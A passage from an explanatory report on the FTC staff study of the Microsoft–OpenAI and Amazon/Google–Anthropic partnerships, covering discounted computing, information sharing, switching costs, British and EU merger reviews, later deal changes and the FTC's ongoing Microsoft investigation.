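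On that assumption, Amazon receives $0.8 billion in an average year, spends $0.48 billion supplying the computing and keeps $0.32 billion. After five years it has kept $1.6 billion, so its net outlay has fallen from $4 billion to $2.4 billion. It still has its whole stake in Anthropic. The result changes a lot with the assumed cost:

| Assumed cost of supplying $1 of computing | Amazon keeps over five years | Net outlay on the first $4 billion |
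|---|---|---|
| 40 cents | $2.4 billion | $1.6 billion |
| 60 cents | $1.6 billion | $2.4 billion |
| 80 cents | $0.8 billion | $3.2 billion |

The calculation also assumes that Amazon would not have earned this money without the investment. The investment did not produce the extra profit if Anthropic would have rented the same computing from Amazon anyway, or if Amazon could have rented the chips to somebody else at the same price. The second is quite plausible, because Amazon told investors in October 2024 that nearly everyone had less AI capacity than demand. In either case, the commitment made Amazon's income more certain but did not make the investment much cheaper.

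Scarcity also protects the investor if its partner fails. One cloud provider wrote that if its partner ran out of money, it could resell the equipment it had built for the partner or use it internally. An ordinary investor in a failed start-up would not have that option.

### Discounted computing

The AI developers got computing power at a discount, and FTC staff found that some of the discounts were significantly larger than certain publicly advertised ones. For comparison, Google publicly offered about 56 percent off some AI computing to customers who committed for three years, and an industry guide suggested that a customer spending $1 million a year with Amazon could reasonably expect 6 percent off.

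That does not prove that the partners got special treatment, because large customers negotiate private discounts that the study did not cover. Staff said they could not tell whether an AI developer that spent as much as Anthropic, but had no investor among the cloud providers, would have got a similar price.

Besides giving OpenAI a discount, Microsoft built a supercomputer exclusively for the company, and in 2020 described it as one of the five most powerful publicly disclosed in the world. Few AI developers could have raised the money to build such a machine themselves. At least one of the five companies took the view in internal documents that only a few players could move beyond the best existing models, and that partnerships with cloud providers were an important way for AI developers to stay ahead.

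### Access to models and staff

All three cloud providers develop their own AI models, so they had reason to want more than a financial return. Multiple partnerships gave the cloud provider access to some of its partner's core technology, such as its models, training methods or source code. In some cases, the provider could also test or commercialise the technology.

At least one cloud provider saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. In at least one case, executives agreed that it made no sense to spend twice on generative AI when the company had already invested in an AI developer. A cloud provider that uses the partnership as a bridge may later become a stronger competitor to its partner, but one that cuts back its own research to avoid spending twice leaves the market with one fewer serious developer.

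In November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft would still have "all of the rights to continue the innovation", as well as the people, computing power and data. The CMA later confirmed that both companies could commercialise OpenAI's intellectual property independently, subject to restrictions.

Using a partner's code takes know-how, which companies shared through their employees. At least one partnership allowed one company's employees to work inside the other, where they could develop products together and spend most of their time with the partner's teams. One company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology and intellectual property. Partners' engineers also helped AI developers fix faults that were holding up their work.

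### Access to finances and model outputs

At least one cloud provider received weekly revenue trends and could see how many customers its partner's own API had. At least one contract explicitly required the AI developer to share financial and performance information, which one of the companies described as "very sensitive".

An investor has an ordinary reason to want such figures, and a cloud provider also needs to know how much computing its largest customers will require, because data centres take a long time to build. One cloud provider wrote that its partnership gave it a "multi-year crystal ball" into the future needs of AI infrastructure. But the figures could also help it decide which of its partner's products to compete with.

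FTC staff found that at least one cloud provider had access to the text or other material that its partner's models produced, and planned to train its own models on it. A developer can often improve a weaker model cheaply by training it to copy a stronger model's answers. The cloud provider expected the data to speed up its work. Staff described the plan but did not report how much training took place.

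Data could also move from the cloud providers to the AI developers. At least one developer sought, or planned to seek, training data from its partner's products. The cloud providers' services, such as search engines and office software, hold much material that AI developers cannot collect from the public web.

### Designing chips together

The cloud providers wanted AI developers to help improve their chips. Anthropic worked with Annapurna Labs, a chip designer Amazon bought in 2015, on future versions of Amazon's Trainium chips. OpenAI tested its models on Microsoft's Maia chip and suggested improvements. Both companies had announced this work before the staff report came out.

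A customer that trains some of the world's largest models can help a chip designer find inefficiencies in its chip and reduce them in the next version. One participant estimated that such work had given its cloud partner's chips better performance for the price. The AI developer may get cheaper computing in return.

According to the documents, at least one cloud provider also saw its partnership as a way to keep a major AI developer from training its models only on a competitor's chips.

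### Selling through the investor

AI developers also gained a route to customers. The cloud platforms Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Azure and Google Vertex AI let businesses choose among models from several developers. The food-delivery company DoorDash, for example, used Bedrock to get the models behind its voice assistant. A company that already keeps its data with Amazon may find it easier to add Anthropic's model, Claude, to its Amazon account than to sign a new contract with Anthropic.

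Cloud providers also put their partners' models into their own products. Microsoft used OpenAI's models in its Bing search engine and office software, and Amazon reportedly planned to use Claude in its Alexa voice assistant. According to internal documents, AI developers were particularly interested in reaching large business customers this way. At least one intended to put its partner's platform ahead of its own service.

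### What the documents revealed

Much of the outline of these partnerships was public before January 2025. The companies or the press had disclosed the main sums, Microsoft's exclusivity, the supercomputer and the work on chips. Three months before the staff report, the CMA had also published the main terms of Amazon's deal, including Anthropic's promise to offer future models on Bedrock.

The internal documents revealed more about how the partnerships worked from day to day. They provided the information about the weekly revenue data, the embedded employees, the comparison of discounts and the plan to train on a partner's outputs, along with most of the evidence about motives. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected to the areas-to-watch chapter but agreed that the documents added "valuable insights" to what was already known.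 All five commissioners voted to let staff publish the report, according to the FTC announcement.

The new material is also the hardest for outsiders to use. A competitor wanting to complain about the plan to train on a partner's outputs would not know which company to name. The FTC has the unredacted documents and could pursue the matter itself, but its staff left several related questions open. In a post accompanying the report, the Office of Technology still asked how cloud providers shared information among their AI, investment and cloud teams.

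## The competition concerns and how they have held up

On 23 July 2024, while FTC staff were still collecting documents for the partnership study, the heads of four competition authorities set out what worried them about AI. Vestager, Cardell and colleagues (2024), in *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products*, signed for the European Commission, Britain's CMA, the US Justice Department and the FTC. They described three risks:

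- A few companies could control what AI developers need: specialised chips, computing power, large amounts of data and expert staff.
- Companies that already dominate digital markets could extend their power into AI, for example by controlling how AI products reach the public.
- Large companies could use partnerships and investments to weaken or co-opt potential challengers, though the officials accepted that some such deals may do no harm.

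The officials also named three principles. "Fair dealing" means that powerful companies should not use their position to shut others out. "Interoperability" means that AI products should work with one another, and the officials promised to look closely at any claim that interoperability would harm privacy or security. "Choice" means that customers should be able to leave a supplier, and that companies should not use investments to avoid merger review.

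The joint statement is not binding and gave the authorities no new powers. The signatories wrote that their decisions would "always remain sovereign and independent". An authority that thought a company had ignored the principle of fair dealing would still have to prove a breach of its own jurisdiction's law. Khan and two of the other three signatories had left office by early 2025.

FTC staff had made much the same argument in a June 2023 post, warning that a company selling both cloud services and AI products might favor itself and its partners over new entrants. They also saw reason for optimism, because freely available image generators had quickly overtaken the commercial ones that inspired them. The staff report's areas-to-watch chapter applies these general worries to the three partnerships.

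### Access to computing and talent

A cloud provider normally makes money by renting computing power to anyone who pays. Once it invests in an AI developer, it also profits when that developer wins customers, so it has a reason to refuse the developer's competitors or charge them more. If those competitors can't find enough computing power elsewhere, they will train weaker models or launch them late, and the public will have fewer good chatbots to choose from.

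Whether a cloud provider gains from refusing to rent chips to its partner's competitor depends on what it gives up. Suppose it could make $40 million by renting chips to a start-up and is entitled to a fifth of its partner's profits. Refusing makes sense only if it raises the partner's profits by at least $200 million, which is a lot to expect from holding back one small competitor. But if chips are scarce, the provider can rent the same ones to somebody else, so refusing costs it almost nothing and even a small benefit to the partner could make it worthwhile.

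AI chips were scarce during the study period. According to FTC staff, one cloud provider wrote internally in 2023 that it could not serve "a growing number of startups" that needed short bursts of computing but couldn't commit to long deals. An internal document also included a complaint that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of the chips. Late that year, AI developers reported waiting months to rent chips from major cloud providers.

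This is evidence of a shortage but not of favouritism, because a cloud provider with no stake in any AI developer might also serve its biggest customers first. To show harm, the FTC would need to find a provider that turned away or overcharged a developer because that developer competed with the provider's partner. That would take evidence from the developers who missed out, whom staff had not questioned. Staff also said any harm would depend on what substitutes were available, and that they did not know whether the provider had since found more capacity for start-ups.

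Rival cloud providers could lose out too. Few customers are large enough to justify building a huge AI data centre, and an AI developer that has to spend billions with its investor has less to spend elsewhere. A smaller cloud provider may then never grow large enough to offer AI developers an alternative.

The concern about talent has much less support. Staff asked whether the partnerships might concentrate scarce researchers in a few companies, and pointed to deals in which Microsoft, Google and Amazon hired the leaders of AI start-ups, such as the one that made Inflection's chief executive the head of Microsoft AI. But none of those deals was one of the three partnerships. A partnership that leaves an AI developer independent could even keep its researchers from moving to the larger company.

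### Switching costs

An AI developer that builds on one cloud gradually gains reasons to stay there. If leaving becomes expensive enough, the cloud provider can raise prices or let its service get worse without losing the developer, and a competitor with a better offer may still fail to win its business.

Some of the costs of switching cloud providers come from the contract. An AI developer that has committed to spend a large sum on its investor's cloud still owes that sum if it rents computing elsewhere. It may also worry about losing future investment if it leaves. Cloud providers can charge for moving data out, which matters to a company with a lot of training data.

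Switching clouds can also be technically difficult. A developer that relies on Amazon's or Google's own chips must change chips when it changes clouds, and its engineers would have to rewrite the software that controls the chips. Amazon's programming tools, for example, work only with Amazon's chips.

Staff used OpenAI's switch to Microsoft's cloud to show how long changing cloud providers can take. The companies announced the switch in July 2019, and 17 months later an OpenAI programmer labelled a change to the company's public code "move to azure". Staff took this as a sign that the switch was still under way. The evidence is thin, because the change was to code for GPT-2, by then an old model, and the programmer may have been tidying up after the main work was done.

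High switching costs do not by themselves show harm to competition. A long commitment can earn the customer a discount and give the cloud provider the confidence to build. It matters more whether the AI developers could have got the money and computing without the restrictive terms, which staff said was unclear. Staff did find that cloud providers were by far the largest source of both money and computing for OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests but doesn't prove that the developers had little bargaining power.

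### What an investor learns about its competitor

A supermarket can see which brands sell well and then launch cheaper versions of its own. A cloud provider that sells AI models could similarly use its partner's sales figures to decide which products to copy, and could also use the partner's technical knowledge to improve its own model. Shoppers often benefit from a supermarket's own brands, and customers might benefit from cheaper AI models too. The harm would come later, if AI developers spent less on new ideas because they expected their investors to take those ideas.

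This concern has the best support in the documents. One company described a risk of cloud providers "cloning" their partners' research. A cloud provider wrote that a partnership would help it learn the "art" of refining models faster than if it waited for its own models to mature. One cloud provider also noted that its partner "continues to feel competitive threat" from it.

Companies outside the partnerships could be affected too. All three cloud providers offer their own models alongside other developers' on their platforms, and at least one compared how often customers used each and made business decisions based on the results. Microsoft had nearly 1,700 models in its catalogue by mid-2024, so it may have been able to observe demand for models from many companies in which it had no stake.

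Staff left open whether any cloud provider had changed its own models because of what it saw. They also said that measuring the advantage would require knowing what information cloud providers without such partnerships had.

### The case for the partnerships

Amazon argues that its investment in Anthropic increases competition. Computing's *CMA clears Amazon’s £3bn investment into AI start-up Anthropic* quoted a spokesperson as saying the company was "helping to spur entry and competition in generative AI".

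The argument is serious because few investors could supply both the money and the chips that a leading model requires. If Anthropic had failed to get them, OpenAI and Google would have faced one fewer strong competitor. Google even helped to finance a rival to its own Gemini models. Compared with losing such a competitor, a delay for some start-ups or lost business for a smaller cloud provider might be a small harm. Competition authorities accept part of this argument. FTC staff noted that a partnership can be preferable to a merger, and the CMA recognised that partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers can lead to more innovation.

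An investor can help create a competitor and also limit how hard it competes. According to the CMA, for instance, Amazon had the right to be told first of any potential change of control at Anthropic, with time to make a counteroffer. That could deter other buyers, who might spend months negotiating only for Amazon to outbid them. The benefits of Amazon's money do not show that Amazon needed this term to invest, so an authority would have to examine such terms one at a time.

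Ferguson also saw AI developers as possible challengers, and wrote that AI may be the greatest threat to the large technology companies since they became dominant. He therefore wanted the FTC not to rush to regulate AI, but also to make sure those companies did not control AI developers "in order to blunt any potential competitive threats".

Ferguson dissented only from the areas-to-watch chapter, which he called speculation. He advised readers to skip it or read it "with tremendous skepticism". The study had taken less than a year and covered only three partnerships between five companies. Staff wrote that analyzing the effects on competition was beyond its scope.

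Holyoak (2025) joined this dissent in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*. She suggested that future work might examine whether agreements between cloud providers and AI developers restricted users' free speech. She gave no example of such a restriction in the three partnerships, so her question was at least as speculative as those she objected to.

Ferguson was right that the study could not support broad conclusions about the industry. The word "speculation" fits the passage on talent well but is less fair to the one on sensitive information, where staff had the companies' own documents and said plainly which questions they could not answer.

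### The British and EU reviews

The CMA investigated all three partnerships, but only to decide whether they counted as mergers under British law. It concluded that none did, each time for a different reason.

The CMA announced on 27 September that Amazon and Anthropic did too little business in Britain for their partnership to qualify for merger review (*Amazon/Anthropic FNTQ*, 2024). Anthropic's British turnover did not exceed £70 million, and the two companies did not together supply a quarter of any product or service. The CMA therefore never had to decide whether Amazon could influence Anthropic's policy.

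The CMA did decide the question for Google. In *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC*, it found no sign that Google could materially influence Anthropic, even though Google supplied money, computing power and a route to customers. The CMA had reviewed a large volume of internal documents, so this is fairly strong evidence that such a partnership doesn't automatically give the investor control. The inquiry also showed that these deals are hard to see from outside. Google's rights were in a side letter first signed in October 2022, and the CMA learned of them only in April 2024, while it was looking into Amazon.

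Microsoft's case was much closer. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc*, Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to influence OpenAI's policy materially since 2019. The CMA wanted to know whether that influence had grown into control, especially after Microsoft's apparent role in getting Altman reinstated in November 2023. It feared that if Microsoft had control, it might keep OpenAI's best models from competing cloud providers and makers of office software.

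In March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" but not control. It relied particularly on recent changes that had made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft for computing. Microsoft had announced the most important change in January, more than a year into the investigation. The change may have been purely commercial, since OpenAI needed more computing than Microsoft was supplying, but it also helped Microsoft with the regulator.

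The BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe* reported that critics linked the decision to a changed political environment. In January, the British government had replaced the CMA's chair with a former head of Amazon's British business. But the legal test and the new contract could explain the decision on their own. Joel Bamford, the CMA's head of mergers, said the decision did not give the partnership "a clean bill of health" on competition.

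The European Commission reached a similar position on Microsoft and OpenAI. Vestager said in June 2024 that the investment was not a merger under EU law because Microsoft had not gained lasting control. She added that officials were asking more questions about exclusivity, but those questions do not appear to have led to a formal case.

### Looser terms and larger deals

Microsoft gave up its exclusive role in stages:

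- **January 2025:** Microsoft kept only a right of first refusal when OpenAI needed new computing capacity, although OpenAI's API still had to run on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft also allowed OpenAI to pursue Stargate, a data-centre venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX that started with $100 billion.
- **October 2025:** Microsoft gave up the right of first refusal. OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, and Microsoft received a stake of about 27 percent.
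- **April 2026:** OpenAI gained the right to sell all its products through any cloud provider. Under the amended agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced, Microsoft remains its primary cloud partner.

*Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reports that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon and Google before the April change to its agreement with Microsoft. OpenAI's products still come to Microsoft's cloud first unless Microsoft cannot or will not support them.

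These changes count against the strongest version of the concern about switching costs. OpenAI had an exclusive contract and a supercomputer built for its models, yet it added other suppliers within a few years. But the exclusivity seems to have hurt the company. In an April memo, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, complained that the Microsoft partnership limited its reach among business customers, according to index.vn. OpenAI was also an unusually strong negotiator by then, and a smaller AI developer might not have got the same terms.

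OpenAI partly loosened its ties to Microsoft by making a similar deal with Amazon. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, index.vn reported, and OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion contract for Amazon's cloud services. Amazon also became the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses.

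Anthropic has also spread its computing purchases across suppliers. In October 2025 it announced plans to use up to a million of Google's AI chips. The next month it agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, while Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Anthropic therefore uses chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, which makes it harder for any one supplier to lock it in.

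The later deals have eased one concern, because cloud providers now compete for the same AI developers, which is good for the developers. They have added to another, because Amazon and Microsoft have each agreed to invest in both OpenAI and Anthropic. If the two investors receive the kind of detailed revenue data that FTC staff found in the earlier partnerships, each could learn the plans of two companies that compete with each other and with its own models. Whether the new contracts provide for this is not public. The size of the deals may also make it harder for start-ups to get computing power, depending on how quickly the cloud providers can add capacity.

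### Shared directors

In January 2025 the FTC and the Justice Department addressed shared directors, another possible link between competitors, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk had sued to stop OpenAI's restructuring and argued, among other things, that OpenAI had illegally shared directors with Microsoft. Section 8 of the Clayton Act generally bars the same person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations. A shared director could pass on secrets or discourage one company from competing with the other.

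OpenAI argued that the claim no longer mattered because those involved, including Reid Hoffman, had left. The agencies answered that a resignation does not automatically end such a claim, since a company could otherwise appoint a shared director again once the case was over. They took no position on whether Musk should win. Ferguson backed the filing, which Fortune (2025) described as supporting Musk, so when he objected to the areas-to-watch chapter a week later, he was not opposing all examination of ties between Microsoft and OpenAI.

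### The antitrust investigation of Microsoft

The FTC has not brought a competition case over any of the three partnerships, but it is investigating Microsoft. According to Fortune's *Microsoft faces broad antitrust investigation from U.S. FTC* (2024), the agency had prepared a detailed demand for information by November 2024, after more than a year of informal interviews with Microsoft's competitors and business partners. Khan approved the demand, and the investigation continued after Ferguson became chair.

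Most of the FTC's inquiry into Microsoft concerns older products. ProPublica reported that the FTC was interested in how Microsoft packages its Office programs with cybersecurity and cloud services. The agency also wants to know whether Microsoft's licences make it harder or more expensive to run Windows and Office on competing clouds.

About a third of the FTC's questions to Microsoft in 2024 dealt with AI, according to Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026). These questions reflected a concern that Microsoft had removed a potential competitor by cancelling some of its own AI work after investing in OpenAI. The staff report does not reveal whether Microsoft was the cloud provider whose executives saw no sense in spending twice on generative AI. Even if it was, the FTC would have to show that the cancelled work would probably have produced a serious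 competitor, and Microsoft could answer that it avoided paying for the same research twice.

In early 2026 the FTC sent demands to at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors, asking about licensing and about Microsoft's practice of building AI into products such as Windows and Office. The demands give the FTC the kind of outside evidence that the partnership study lacked. Building AI into these products clearly resembles Microsoft's bundling of a web browser with Windows, which the Justice Department challenged in the 1990s. Feiner wrote in *Microsoft could be the next Big Tech antitrust target* that the investigation could end a long period in which the company had mostly escaped the lawsuits facing its peers.

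British regulators are looking at similar practices. *Microsoft's business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator* (Woollacott, 2026) reported in October that the CMA was concerned Microsoft made it too difficult for customers to switch services. As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have filed a complaint against Microsoft or announced that it had closed the investigation.
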